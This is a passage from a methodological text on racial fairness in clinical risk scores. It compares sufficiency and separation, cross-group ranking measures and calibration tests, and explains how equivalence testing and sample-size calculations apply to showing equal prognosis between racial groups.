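Nobody needs exact equality in practice, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades when small differences are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem. If each condition holds to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than

$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\!\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right),$$

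or people who have the event score at least 1 − f(ε) on average in both groups, which is close to perfect prediction.

This bound is weak when the base rates are fairly close. With rates of 11.5% and 19.5%, it constrains the scores only when ε is below 0.64%. The equation for the two lines gives a stronger result. If the score is exactly calibrated and patients who die have the same average score in both groups, the ratio of the survivors' average scores must equal the ratio of the base-rate odds. In the example, the survivors' average is 1.86 times as high in group 2 as in group 1, however accurate the score is, unless it is perfect.

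Tolerances in percentage points leave more room. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows, by analysis and by experiments on five datasets, that a small margin of error lets many models satisfy equal PPV, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates together, even with a moderate difference in base rates. Chouldechova's identity makes this plausible. Suppose a difference of five points is acceptable on each measure. PPV could be 37.5% in group 1 and 42.5% in group 2, with true positive rates of 52.5% and 47.5%. The false positive rates would then be 11.4% and 15.6%, so all three measures would be within the margin. (Whether any real score could reach these rates depends on how well it predicts.)

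However, a survivor in group 2 would still be 37% more likely than one in group 1 to get an unnecessary flag. Many clinical outcomes are rare, and for these, rates that differ by only a few percentage points can have a large ratio. These results also concern rates at a chosen cutoff, so they don't show that a continuous score can come close to both sufficiency and separation over its whole range.

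Some researchers look for the best compromise among the criteria. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, use integer programming to adjust a trained model's output so that violations of independence, separation and equal predictive value all stay small. They report only a slight loss of performance. Benger and Ligett study the best attainable combinations of deviation from sufficiency and deviation from separation. When the inputs determine a person's race, these combinations form a convex curve along which reducing one deviation increases the other. Because the curve is convex, a compromise halfway between two points on it does at least as well as their average.

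### Error rates depend on how risk is spread

Equal base rates make it possible for a score to satisfy all the criteria, but they don't guarantee it. A score that assigns every patient the base rate satisfies them all, but it gives the doctor no information about individual patients. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, even with equal base rates, any score that meets their three conditions is less accurate than the true risk, unless the true risk also meets them.

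Even when base rates are equal, a score that satisfies sufficiency often has different error rates across groups. A third group in the example could have 500 patients at the low level, 120 at the middle and 380 at the top. At the same risks of 5%, 15% and 40%, 195 of the 1,000 would die, as in group 2. But flagging the top level would give a true positive rate of 77.9% in group 3, against 61.5% in group 2, and a false positive rate of 28.3%, against 22.4%. The rates differ because group 3 has more patients at the low and top levels and fewer in the middle.

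For a calibrated score, the distribution of scores within a group determines the error rates at any cutoff t. The true positive rate, for example, is

$$\text{TPR}_a(t) = \frac{E[\,S \cdot \mathbf{1}(S>t) \mid A=a\,]}{E[\,S \mid A=a\,]},$$

where **1**(S > t) is 1 for patients above the cutoff and 0 for the rest. The averages in the balance conditions work similarly. If a group's scores have mean m and variance v, patients who go on to have the event have an average score of m + v/m. This comes to 29.6% in group 2 and 33.2% in group 3, which have the same mean but different variances.

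For the same reason, error rates change with the choice of patients. Suppose the hospital scores another 1,000 people from group 2, all at the low level, and 50 of them die. The false positive rate in group 2 falls from 22.4% to 10.3%, because the survivors now include 950 more unflagged people. The true positive rate falls from 61.5% to 49.0%. No earlier patient's score, risk or treatment has changed. A gap in error rates can therefore reflect a flawed score, a difference in how risk is distributed, or both, and a researcher can't tell which from the rates alone.

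Similar error rates also do not show that a score is sound. The race-blind blood pressure model from the previous section gave a score of 15% to patients whose true risk was 10% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. If a hospital flags everyone with that score, it flags 40% of each group. The true positive rate is 57.1% in both groups, and the false positive rate is 38.7% in group 1 and 37.2% in group 2. The model satisfies independence exactly and separation almost exactly, but it understates the risk of every flagged patient in group 2 by a quarter.

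### Measuring separation without a cutoff

Many clinical scores have no single agreed cutoff, so researchers have devised measures of separation for the whole score. Becker and colleagues take the absolute difference in true positive rates between two groups at every possible cutoff and average these differences, weighting each cutoff by how many people have that score. They do the same for false positive rates. For COMPAS, the average gap between Black and White defendants was 0.16 among people who did not reoffend and 0.15 among those who did. The corresponding sufficiency gap was 0.03 and not statistically significant. In the three-level example, the same calculation gives separation gaps of 0.18 among patients who die and 0.19 among survivors, although the sufficiency gap is exactly zero.

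Other measures work by ranking pairs of people. The ordinary AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Calculating it separately for each group shows how well the score ranks patients within that group, but not how it ranks patients from different groups against each other. The cross-group version, xAUC, which Kallus and Zhou introduced in 2019, takes one patient from each group:

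$$\text{xAUC}_{a,b} = P(S_i > S_j \mid Y_i = 1,\, Y_j = 0,\, A_i = a,\, A_j = b).$$

Here patient i, from group a, has the event, and patient j, from group b, does not. If separation holds, swapping the groups doesn't change the value, so a gap between the two versions shows that separation has failed, but not that sufficiency has failed. With ties counted as half, the two running examples give the following values.

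| Score | Same risk at the same score? | Patient from group 1 dies, patient from group 2 lives | Patient from group 2 dies, patient from group 1 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level score | Yes | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Race-blind blood pressure score | No | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The perfectly sufficient score has the large gap. Its AUC is 0.73 within each group, so it ranks patients about equally well in both. But group 2 has higher risks, and therefore higher scores, both among patients who die and among those who live. When a patient who dies is compared with a survivor from the other group, this difference makes a correct ranking more likely if the patient who dies is from group 2 and less likely if that patient is from group 1. The blood pressure score has almost no gap because it doesn't reflect a real difference in risk between the groups.

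In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang and colleagues extend the idea to survival times. Their measure, xCI, is the chance that the patient with the earlier event had the higher score, given which group each patient comes from. They weight the pairs to allow for different drop-out rates in each group. They prove that the ordinary concordance index, the equivalent of the AUC for survival data, is a weighted average of the xCIs. If one group tends to live longer, pairs in which its member has the earlier event are relatively rare and get little weight, so the overall index can be good even when the score ranks those pairs poorly.

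Wang and colleagues tested the measure on models of ten-year stroke risk, using data on Black and White participants from three American cohort studies. In a Cox model, the standard regression for survival data, concordance was 0.72 within the Black group and 0.75 within the White group. In pairs with one participant from each group, the model ranked the two correctly 83% of the time when the Black participant had the earlier stroke, but only 62% of the time when the White participant did. Wang and colleagues regard this kind of asymmetry as undesirable because it could lead to unequal treatment. They may be right for some uses, but the figures are very similar to those of the three-level score, which contains no error. Only comparing predicted with observed stroke rates in each group could show whether the model exaggerates the difference in risk between the groups or estimates it correctly.

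Their own analysis of a simplified model shows why. Raising the predicted risk of everyone in one group improves the ranking of pairs in which that group's member has the earlier event, and worsens the ranking of pairs in which the other group's member does. Ranking within each group stays the same. A developer can therefore close the gap by shifting one group's predictions, but if the groups truly differ in risk, the shift can make the predictions wrong.

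Wang and colleagues also fitted models of mortality to data on 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county aged 50 or over. With sex as an input, the Cox model ranked pairs of a man and a woman correctly 80% of the time when the man died first and 43% when the woman did. Without sex, the figures were 64% and 63%, and concordance within each sex barely changed. Because women live longer, the model without sex may well fail sufficiency, as the race-blind blood pressure model does, even though it looks clearly fairer on this measure.

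With k groups there are k² of these comparisons. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose a single number per group, calculated from all pairs that include at least one patient from that group. They call it gAUC for yes/no outcomes and gCI for survival times. They applied both to PREVENT, an American Heart Association equation that predicts cardiovascular risk without using race, in 166,088 patients. The outcome was atherosclerotic disease, such as a heart attack.

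| Measure | Black patients | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance within the group | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| gCI | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| AUC within the group | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.785 |
| gAUC | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.710 |

Asian patients have the best result on gCI and the worst on gAUC for the same equation and disease. Wang, Hong and colleagues call the two patterns related but not identical, and they don't explain the reversal. Without an explanation, it is hard to base any conclusion about Asian patients on either number. They acknowledge that the measures don't capture calibration.

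The simplification also loses information when there are only two groups. Every cross-group pair then counts towards both groups' results, whichever patient had the event, so the two directions largely cancel out. In the three-level example, gAUC is 0.75 in both groups, which hides the gap between 0.58 and 0.86.

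## How do clinical researchers test for sufficiency?

Researchers test whether a score is sufficient by comparing the outcomes of patients from different racial groups who had the same score. Few patients share exactly the same value of a continuous score, so researchers usually use a regression to estimate the outcome at every score for each group, then check whether the estimates differ.

### Before the regression

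Researchers should fix the score, the outcome, the time horizon and the groups before they look at any results, because changing any of these changes the question. A predicted risk can be sufficient for death within ten years but not within two, and it can stop being sufficient when it is rounded into categories. Each extra combination tested adds another chance of finding a difference by accident. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) ran 112 tests for differences by race and by sex across 28 models of death within a year of a heart transplant. Even if no differences existed, one would expect five or six of those tests to give p < 0.05.

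Researchers need to choose the outcome carefully if doctors already act on the score. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, point out that when one subgroup gets an effective treatment more often, fewer of its members have the event, so the score seems to overestimate their risk. Suppose a score of 20% is right for untreated patients in both groups, but half of group 2 gets a drug that halves the risk and nobody in group 1 does. The event rates at that score are then 20% in group 1 and 15% in group 2, so the score fails a sufficiency test based on observed events even though it would pass one based on outcomes without treatment. Neher and Wolfson estimate the untreated outcome by combining a model of who gets treated with a model of what happens to untreated patients, a method that requires at least one of the two models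 to be right.

Researchers next check that both groups have patients at the same scores. If lung volumes run from 2 to 6 litres in group 1 and from 1 to 4 litres in group 2, the data can only show whether the two groups have the same prognosis at volumes from 2 to 4 litres. A regression still estimates a group difference for the whole range, but outside the overlap that estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

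Researchers then plot the outcome against the score, with a separate curve for each group. They often divide each group into tenths by score and plot each tenth's event rate against its average score. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, gives recommendations from a 14-member expert panel. It includes such a plot for predicted diabetes in more than a million Americans with prediabetes. When the model leaves out race, the points for Black patients lie above the diagonal, so more of them developed diabetes than the model predicted. Adding race to the model moves the points onto the diagonal, where predicted and observed rates match.

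Comparing the groups within broad score bands, such as 10% to 20%, can mislead. If group 2's patients cluster near the top of a band and group 1's near the bottom, their event rates will differ even when the score is sufficient. Marking each group's average score within the band shows whether this is happening.

### Reading the group term and the product term

For a yes/no outcome, the usual regression is logistic:

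$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 A + \beta_3\,(S \times A).$$

Here p is the risk of the event, and A is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. Sufficiency requires both β₂ and β₃ to be zero. If only β₂ differs from zero, the groups' log-odds differ by the same amount at every score. If β₃ differs from zero, the difference changes with the score.

Suppose the log-odds are −3 + 0.8S in group 1, and 0.4 higher in group 2 at every score. The product term is zero.

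| Score | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 14.2% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 19.8% | 26.9% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 45.0% | 9.6 |

The odds ratio is 1.49 at every score, but the absolute gap in risk more than doubles from the lowest score to the highest. A researcher who reports only the odds ratio leaves the doctor to work out what it means at a given score. The largest gap also isn't necessarily the most important. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 12%, the gap changes the decision only for patients with a score of 1.

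If β₂ is instead −0.8 and β₃ is 0.4, the risk at a score of 1 is 10.0% in group 1 and 6.9% in group 2. At a score of 2 it is 19.8% in both groups, and at a score of 3 it is 35.4% and 45.0%. If most patients score around 2, a regression without the product term could easily give a group term close to zero. The researcher would then conclude that the score is sufficient, despite a gap in risk of nearly ten percentage points among the sickest patients.

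Once the model includes the product term, the group term measures the gap between groups at a score of exactly zero. In this example, that gap is an odds ratio of 0.45, at a score that perhaps no patient has. If a typical score is first subtracted from everyone's score, the group term measures the gap at that typical score instead. Sufficiency concerns both the group term and the product term, so the appropriate test is a joint one.

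All of this assumes that the regression has the right shape. Suppose that in both groups, patients with score S lose an average of 20 + 10S² millilitres of lung capacity a year. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the average score is 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. Group 2 makes up a tenth of the sample. A regression with a straight line for the score and a group term would give an estimate that group 2 loses 8 millilitres a year more than group 1 at the same score. Adding a product term doesn't help, because the best straight line is flat in group 1 and rises by 20 millilitres per point in group 2, so the curve still shows up as a racial difference.

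Researchers can avoid this by fitting a flexible curve, such as a spline, which joins short smooth pieces. They can also use a test that assumes no particular shape. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) proposes one that had comparatively high power in simulations. The test compares outcomes with predicted risks and doesn't compare groups, so on its own it tests calibration rather than sufficiency.

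### Calibration intercepts and slopes by group

When the score is itself a predicted risk, p̂, researchers usually enter its log-odds in the regression. As *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* sets it out, the model is

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(\hat p),$$

where logit means log-odds. Perfect calibration gives an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. An intercept below 0 suggests predictions that are too high overall. A slope below 1 suggests predictions that are too extreme, and a slope above 1 suggests predictions that are not spread out enough. Many studies estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1 and call the result calibration-in-the-large.

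Sufficiency requires the groups to have the same calibration curve, so within this model they must share an intercept and a slope. A standard test of calibration checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) calls this the Cox recalibration test, which is different from Cox regression for survival data. Groups can share other values, so a score that fails this test may still be sufficient. Passing in one group and failing in another doesn't show that the groups differ either, because the same error is harder to detect in a smaller group. To compare the groups, researchers have to fit one regression to all patients and include group terms.

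Pigot and colleagues did this for their heart transplant models, using 9,255 patients from 2020 to 2022. They first let the intercept vary by group. Then, with separate intercepts already in place, they let the slope vary too, so that the second test measured only the difference in slope. The predictions were too high overall, and depending on the model, patients died at 64% to 92% of the predicted rate. But only three of the 112 tests gave p < 0.05, fewer than chance alone would be expected to produce. So the models were clearly miscalibrated, with little sign that the miscalibration depended on race. (Whether 859 deaths are enough to rule out an important difference is a separate matter.)

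Two of the three low p-values came from tests of IMPACT, a published score and the only one of the five original models that uses race and sex as inputs. Its overall calibration differed by race (p = 0.002), but 112 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about one time in five. The tests weren't independent, because every model scored the same patients, so this figure is only a rough guide.

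Calibration curves can differ even when they have the same intercept and slope. *X-CAL* (2021), a paper on calibrating survival models, shows curves that have an ideal slope but are visibly wrong. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that of 40 papers that used the slope, 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

The ratio of observed to expected events is even less informative, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so it can equal 1 even when those errors are large. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the ratio was 1.00 for both Black and White patients. The average distance between predicted and observed risk along the calibration curve was small in every subgroup, but somewhat larger for Black patients (0.015) than for the others (0.008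 to 0.012).

An older approach, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, sorts patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compares the observed and expected numbers of events in each group. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) notes that the result can change from rejection to acceptance when only the number of groups changes.

Testing only the usual racial categories can also miss a problem in a smaller group. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) presents a test for whether a model is poorly calibrated in any subgroup. Neher and Wolfson's method searches for such subgroups by splitting patients in steps, each time on the characteristic that shows the greatest discrepancy. In six models that predict death after a heart attack, it repeatedly split patients by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. These methods widen the search beyond race, but they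 don't replace a direct comparison of racial groups.

### Why the C statistic is the wrong test

The C statistic, or AUC, measures how well a score ranks patients within a group. Halving every prediction in group 2 would change the risk that each score corresponds to in that group, but it would leave the group's C statistic unchanged. The race-blind blood pressure model described earlier has a C statistic of 0.59 in group 1 and 0.60 in group 2, yet group 2 has twice the risk at each score.

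Unequal C statistics don't show that sufficiency fails, either. The three-level score from the previous section is sufficient, but its C statistic is 0.73 in group 2 and 0.77 in group 3. It is higher in group 3 because more of those patients have scores at the extremes, which makes them easier to rank.

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues predicted the three-year risk of recurrence in 4,230 patients who had had surgery. Their model without race had an overall calibration slope of 1.00. Black patients had the highest AUC of the four racial and ethnic groups, 0.79, but also the worst calibration, with a slope of 1.51 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93). The model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. When the researchers added race and let its effect vary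 with cancer stage, the slope for Black patients improved to 1.09, while their AUC fell to 0.76. The confidence intervals of the two AUCs overlap widely, so the fall may be noise. Comparing only AUCs across groups would not have revealed the first model's poor calibration for Black patients.

*Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* reports a similar combination. Under each of three methods for filling in missing data, the model's C statistic was slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients, but its calibration was poorer for Black patients than for any other group. The heart transplant models showed the reverse, with an AUC 0.030 to 0.069 lower in Black than in White recipients but few detectable differences in calibration.

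GUIDE recommends both the AUC and calibration for comparing racial groups, because neither depends much on base rates, and prefers calibration for judging whether a model is valid in each group. Only calibration tests for sufficiency. Error rates and predictive values at a cutoff can differ between groups even when a score is sufficient. In a simulation by Ladin and colleagues with perfect calibration in both groups, the positive predictive value at a cutoff of 10% was 14% in one group and 18% in the other.

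### Survival times

For time to death, researchers generally use Cox regression, which models the death rate at each moment of follow-up:

$$h(t \mid S, A) = h_0(t)\,\exp\big(\beta_1 S + \beta_2 A + \beta_3\,(S \times A)\big).$$

The baseline rate h₀(t) can take any shape over time. Researchers often fit the model twice, first with race alone and then with the score added. If the score is sufficient, the hazard ratio for race should be 1 in the second model.

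To see why, suppose patients at each level of the three-level score die at a constant rate that produces the ten-year risks of 5%, 15% and 40%. Group 2 has more patients at the high level, so at the start of follow-up its overall death rate is 1.79 times that of group 1. Patients at the same level die at the same rate in both groups, so the hazard ratio for race is 1 once the regression includes the level.

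Only the second hazard ratio, from the model that includes the score, is relevant to sufficiency. If two groups have the same overall survival but different scores, the race hazard ratio is 1 without the score in the model and moves away from 1 with it. The size of the change between the two models is also hard to interpret. In the logistic example with an odds ratio of 1.49 at every score, suppose that half of each group scores 1 and half scores 3. The odds ratio for group is then 1.43 without the score in the model and 1.49 with it, even though the two groups have the same distribution of scores. Hazard ratios can shift in the same way, so showing that a score "explains" a certain share of a racial gap in survival should not count as a test of sufficiency.

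A race hazard ratio of 1 can also be misleading. If the model has no product term between race and score, a higher death rate in group 2 at low scores can cancel out a lower one at high scores. If the model misspecifies how the hazard changes with the score, the error can bias the race hazard ratio and hide a real difference or create a false one.

Cox regression also assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant during follow-up. If it changes, the estimate is a kind of average, and an early excess of deaths can cancel out a later deficit. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, compared Indigenous with other patients among 249,958 people admitted to Australian intensive care units. Indigenous patients' survival fell increasingly behind for about three weeks. The gap then narrowed, and by 180 days the estimate slightly favoured them, although the confidence intervals included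 zero from day 80 onwards. These differences are between the groups overall rather than between patients with the same score, but a gap at a fixed score can change direction in the same way. Researchers can detect this by letting the race term vary with time or by comparing survival at several time points.

Censoring affects the plots as well as the regression, because researchers can't just count ten-year deaths when some patients left after six years. Researchers usually sort patients by predicted risk and estimate survival in each band with the Kaplan–Meier method, as *X-CAL* describes. The method calculates the chance of surviving each interval from the patients still under observation, then multiplies those chances together. It assumes that patients who leave would have fared like those who stay. Plečko considers this reasonable when follow-up ends for administrative reasons. The assumption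 is much less reasonable if the sickest patients in one group tend to drop out.

Pigot and colleagues instead excluded patients who had less than a year of follow-up and no recorded death. Wang and colleagues warn against this, but the exclusion removed only 2.1% of otherwise eligible patients, so it probably made little difference.

Another method compares each patient's observed events with the number the model expects over that patient's own follow-up. *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation* (2019) does this with Poisson regression, a model for counts. The method works when the event is rare, or when the researcher divides follow-up into short segments. Adding a term for racial group to the regression would make this calibration check a test of sufficiency.

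Competing causes of death make the outcome ambiguous. Suppose patients with a certain score die of heart disease at a rate of 2% a year in both groups, while other causes kill 1% a year in group 1 and 5% in group 2. Over ten years, 17.3% of group 1 and 14.4% of group 2 die of heart disease. Group 2 has fewer such deaths because more of its members die of something else first. A Cox model that treats those other deaths as censored gives a race hazard ratio of 1 and an estimated risk of 18.1% for both groups, which is what the risk would be if there were no other causes of death. The score is therefore sufficient for the rate of heart deaths but not for a patient's actual chance of dying of heart disease within ten years, which is usually what the patient wants to know. Using death from any cause as the outcome avoids the ambiguity, but it measures a broader risk.

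Some researchers do want to know what would happen without the competing event. Plečko estimated time to readmission as if no patient could die first. The data can't show how readmission and death are related, so he repeated the analysis under three assumed strengths of that relationship. The results were too uncertain for firm conclusions about direct effects.

### What adjustment changes

Published studies seldom compare patients on the score alone. They often adjust for age, height, smoking or income as well, by adding these variables to the regression. If X stands for the added variables, the study then tests

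$$Y \perp A \mid (S, X) \qquad\text{and not}\qquad Y \perp A \mid S.$$

Neither condition implies the other. The two examples below concern patients who all have the same score.

| Example | Group | Risk if younger | Risk if older | Share who are older | Risk at this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| A | 2 | 10% | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
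| B | 2 | 15% | 35% | 25% | 20% |

In example A, a study that adjusts for age finds no racial difference in risk, even though patients with the same score have a 15% risk in one group and a 25% risk in the other. In example B, patients with the same score have the same risk in both groups, but a study that adjusts for age finds a higher risk in group 2.

The relevant test depends on what information doctors use alongside the score. Doctors know their patients' ages, so a test that adjusts for age is appropriate if they consider age when interpreting the score. They rarely know a patient's income. A finding of equal prognosis after adjusting for income may help explain why racial groups with the same score have different prognoses, but that difference remains for a doctor who reads the score alone.

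In lung function testing, a regression that includes lung volume, age, sex and height compares people who match on all four. Even if race doesn't help predict outcomes among those people, it may still do so among all patients with the same lung volume, or among all with the same z-score, if one racial group is older.

Adjustment can even reveal a difference where the overall comparison shows almost none. Plečko separated the difference in survival between Indigenous and other intensive care patients into parts. The overall difference was close to zero because the parts largely cancelled out. Among patients of the same age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation, diagnosis and severity of illness, Indigenous patients survived longer. Their lower average age also improved their survival, but their greater burden of illness reduced it by almost three percentage points after 50 days. Plečko was explaining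 a disparity rather than testing a score. But a study that adjusted for all these variables and called the result "equal prognosis at the same severity score" would be mislabelling it, because a doctor who uses the score alone does not hold the other variables fixed.

### How often anyone checks

Reviews count different things, but they suggest that researchers rarely test sufficiency. *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), a systematic review of research on bias in models built on electronic health records, found 12 studies that used fairness metrics. Nine tested separation, three tested independence and one tested sufficiency. Because these studies were about bias, ordinary prediction studies probably test sufficiency even less often.

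In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree and Lin reviewed 45 widely cited papers from high-impact journals, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None used a fairness metric. Some may still have examined sufficiency, because Rountree and Lin class calibration as an ordinary measure of performance. They list error rates, predictive values and rates of positive predictions as common fairness metrics. Some of the papers compared discrimination or calibration across subgroups, but not routinely, and Rountree and Lin don't report how many compared calibration by race.

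The available fairness metrics may be part of the reason. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) lists 62 metrics from 41 papers. Only five are based on calibration, while 11 are based on discrimination and 33 depend on a cutoff. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUCs to measure differences in discrimination. They advise caution with the calibration metrics, partly because the definitions are vague, and ask for a calibration plot for each subgroup alongside them. For testing sufficiency, the plots are more useful than any of the single-number metrics.

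Many studies don't report enough for others to test for sufficiency. *Prediction models for incident stroke in the community*, a systematic review, could not pool calibration results because too few studies reported them, and poor reporting of race limited any assessment by group. GUIDE recommends that developers routinely report performance by racial group. Ladin and colleagues also say that developers should show calibration by group when they remove race from an existing calculator. They note that developers did not do this for every recent revision. These revisions include calculators for urinary infections in children, vaginal birth after a caesarean and kidney function.

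Researchers who want to test for sufficiency may lack data on enough patients from each racial group. Only 24 of the 45 papers in Rountree and Lin's review had data on race or ethnicity. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with such data, 13 drew more than half their participants from a single group.

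## When does finding no difference show that prognosis is the same?

A study shows that two groups have the same prognosis only if it rules out every difference large enough to matter. A race term that isn't statistically significant doesn't do that by itself, because data that are compatible with no difference may be just as compatible with a large one.

One lung function study found a hazard ratio of 1.24 between racial groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.69. The interval includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant. If the comparison group has a ten-year risk of death of 10% and hazards are proportional, the other group's risk is 1 − 0.9 raised to the power of the hazard ratio. The confidence interval then corresponds to risks from 9.1% to 16.3%, with a best estimate of 12.2%.

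Two equal groups with about 160 deaths in total would give an interval of this width. A study of that size would miss a true hazard ratio of 1.25 about seven times in ten. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but not for it.

*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses 15 findings of "no effect" that a large cancer biology project had tried to replicate. The project counted a replication as successful if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 passed. When Pawel and colleagues instead required both studies to rule out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit, only 4 passed. The other 11 were inconclusive. Under the project's rule, a researcher could "replicate" almost any null result by making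 the second study small enough.

### Choosing a margin first

Ordinary tests cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* points out, but they can show that it is too small to matter. This is called equivalence testing. The researcher chooses a margin, assumes that the groups differ by at least that much, and claims equivalence only if the data contradict that assumption.

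With a margin of 1.25, equivalence means that the true hazard ratio lies between 0.80 (1 divided by 1.25) and 1.25. The researcher runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against ratios of 1.25 or more and one against ratios of 0.80 or less. Both tests succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range. In the lung function example, the 90% interval runs from 0.96 to 1.61, so it would pass only with a margin above 1.61. With a margin that wide, risks of 10% and 15.6% would count as equivalent.

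A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 20,000 deaths split equally between two groups, an estimated hazard ratio of 1.04 has a p-value of about 0.006 and a 90% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.06. The score is not strictly sufficient, but the groups are equivalent at a margin of 1.10.

Pawel and colleagues recommend that experts in the subject set the margin in a registered protocol before the study begins. Otherwise a researcher can look at the interval and pick a margin that just contains it. For a clinical score, it is best to base the margin on the decision the score informs. Around a risk of 10%, a hazard ratio margin of 1.25 allows risks from 8.1% to 12.3%. If doctors should treat patients whose risk is above 12%, that margin is slightly too wide. Around a risk of 40%, the same margin allows risks from 33.5% to 47.2%.

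Margins from treatment trials are a poor guide to whether prognosis is the same. *Investigating non-inferiority or equivalence in time-to-event data under non-proportional hazards* (Möllenhoff and Tresch, 2023) reports that trials often allow survival to differ by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even with a 10-point margin, ten-year risks of 10% and 19% would count as equivalent.

The time horizon matters as much as the size of the margin. Hsueh, Liu and Yao (2004), in *Sample Size for Evaluation of Equivalence and Non-inferiority Tests*, describe a breast surgery trial in which 95% of patients are free of disease after five years. The aim is to show that a gentler operation is at most five percentage points worse, which requires only one of the two one-sided tests. If the limit applies at five years, it corresponds to a hazard ratio of 2.05, and 24 patients per group are enough under the assumed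 model. If it applies throughout the first 15 years, the hazard ratio is 1.39 and the trial needs 114 per group. If it applies at all times, the hazard ratio is 1.15 and the trial needs 669 per group, because under the model the disease-free survival curves are furthest apart after 90.5 years.

Bayes factors are an alternative to a margin. They compare how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a chosen range of possible differences, and the result depends heavily on that range. In the lung function example, if the alternative is that the hazard ratio probably lies between 0.02 and 50, the data favour no difference by about 5 to 1. If the range is a more realistic 0.68 to 1.48, the factor is about 0.9, so the data hardly favour either. Allowing for implausibly large differences can therefore make a weak study look like evidence of equality.

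### How many deaths equivalence requires

Hsueh and colleagues derive the number of patients a study needs. Multiplying by the share of patients who die gives the number of deaths:

$$d = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2}{\rho(1-\rho)\,(\ln m)^2}.$$

Here m is the margin, ρ is the share of patients in one group, α is the level of each one-sided test, and β is the chance of missing equivalence when the hazard ratio is exactly 1. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 and 1.282 for tests at 5% with 80% power. The formula assumes proportional hazards and the same pattern of drop-out in both groups.

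With groups of equal size, an equivalence test requires about 690 deaths for a margin of 1.25 and about 3,800 for a margin of 1.10. The ordinary test requires about 630 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 1.25 with the same power, according to Schoenfeld's formula in the CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations*. Narrowing the margin therefore adds far more to the required number of deaths than switching to equivalence testing does.

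If one group is small, ρ(1 − ρ) shrinks and the number of deaths rises.

| Share of patients in the smaller group | Deaths needed, margin 1.25 | Of these, in the smaller group | Deaths needed, margin 1.10 | Of these, in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 690 | 344 | 3,770 | 1,885 |
| 20% | 1,070 | 215 | 5,890 | 1,178 |
| 10% | 1,910 | 191 | 10,470 | 1,047 |
| 4% | 4,480 | 179 | 24,550 | 982 |

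Adding patients from the larger group helps only up to a point. However many there are, the study needs at least 172 deaths in the smaller group for a margin of 1.25 and 943 for a margin of 1.10. If the ten-year risk of death is 10%, observing 943 deaths means following more than 9,000 people from the smaller group for ten years.

The heart transplant study by Pigot and colleagues had 859 deaths. By this formula, that would be enough for a margin of about 1.22 if the groups were equal in size, but only about 1.40 if one group made up a tenth of the patients. (Their outcome was death within a year rather than time to death, so these figures are approximate.)

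Real studies usually need more deaths than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the true hazard ratio is exactly 1. With 690 deaths in equal groups and a true ratio of 1.10, the power to show equivalence at a margin of 1.25 falls from 80% to about 51%. The formula also doesn't account for adjusting for the score. If race and the score are correlated, their effects are harder to separate, and the required number of deaths is the formula's result divided by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in race that the score accounts for. An R² of 0.2 raises 690 to about 860.

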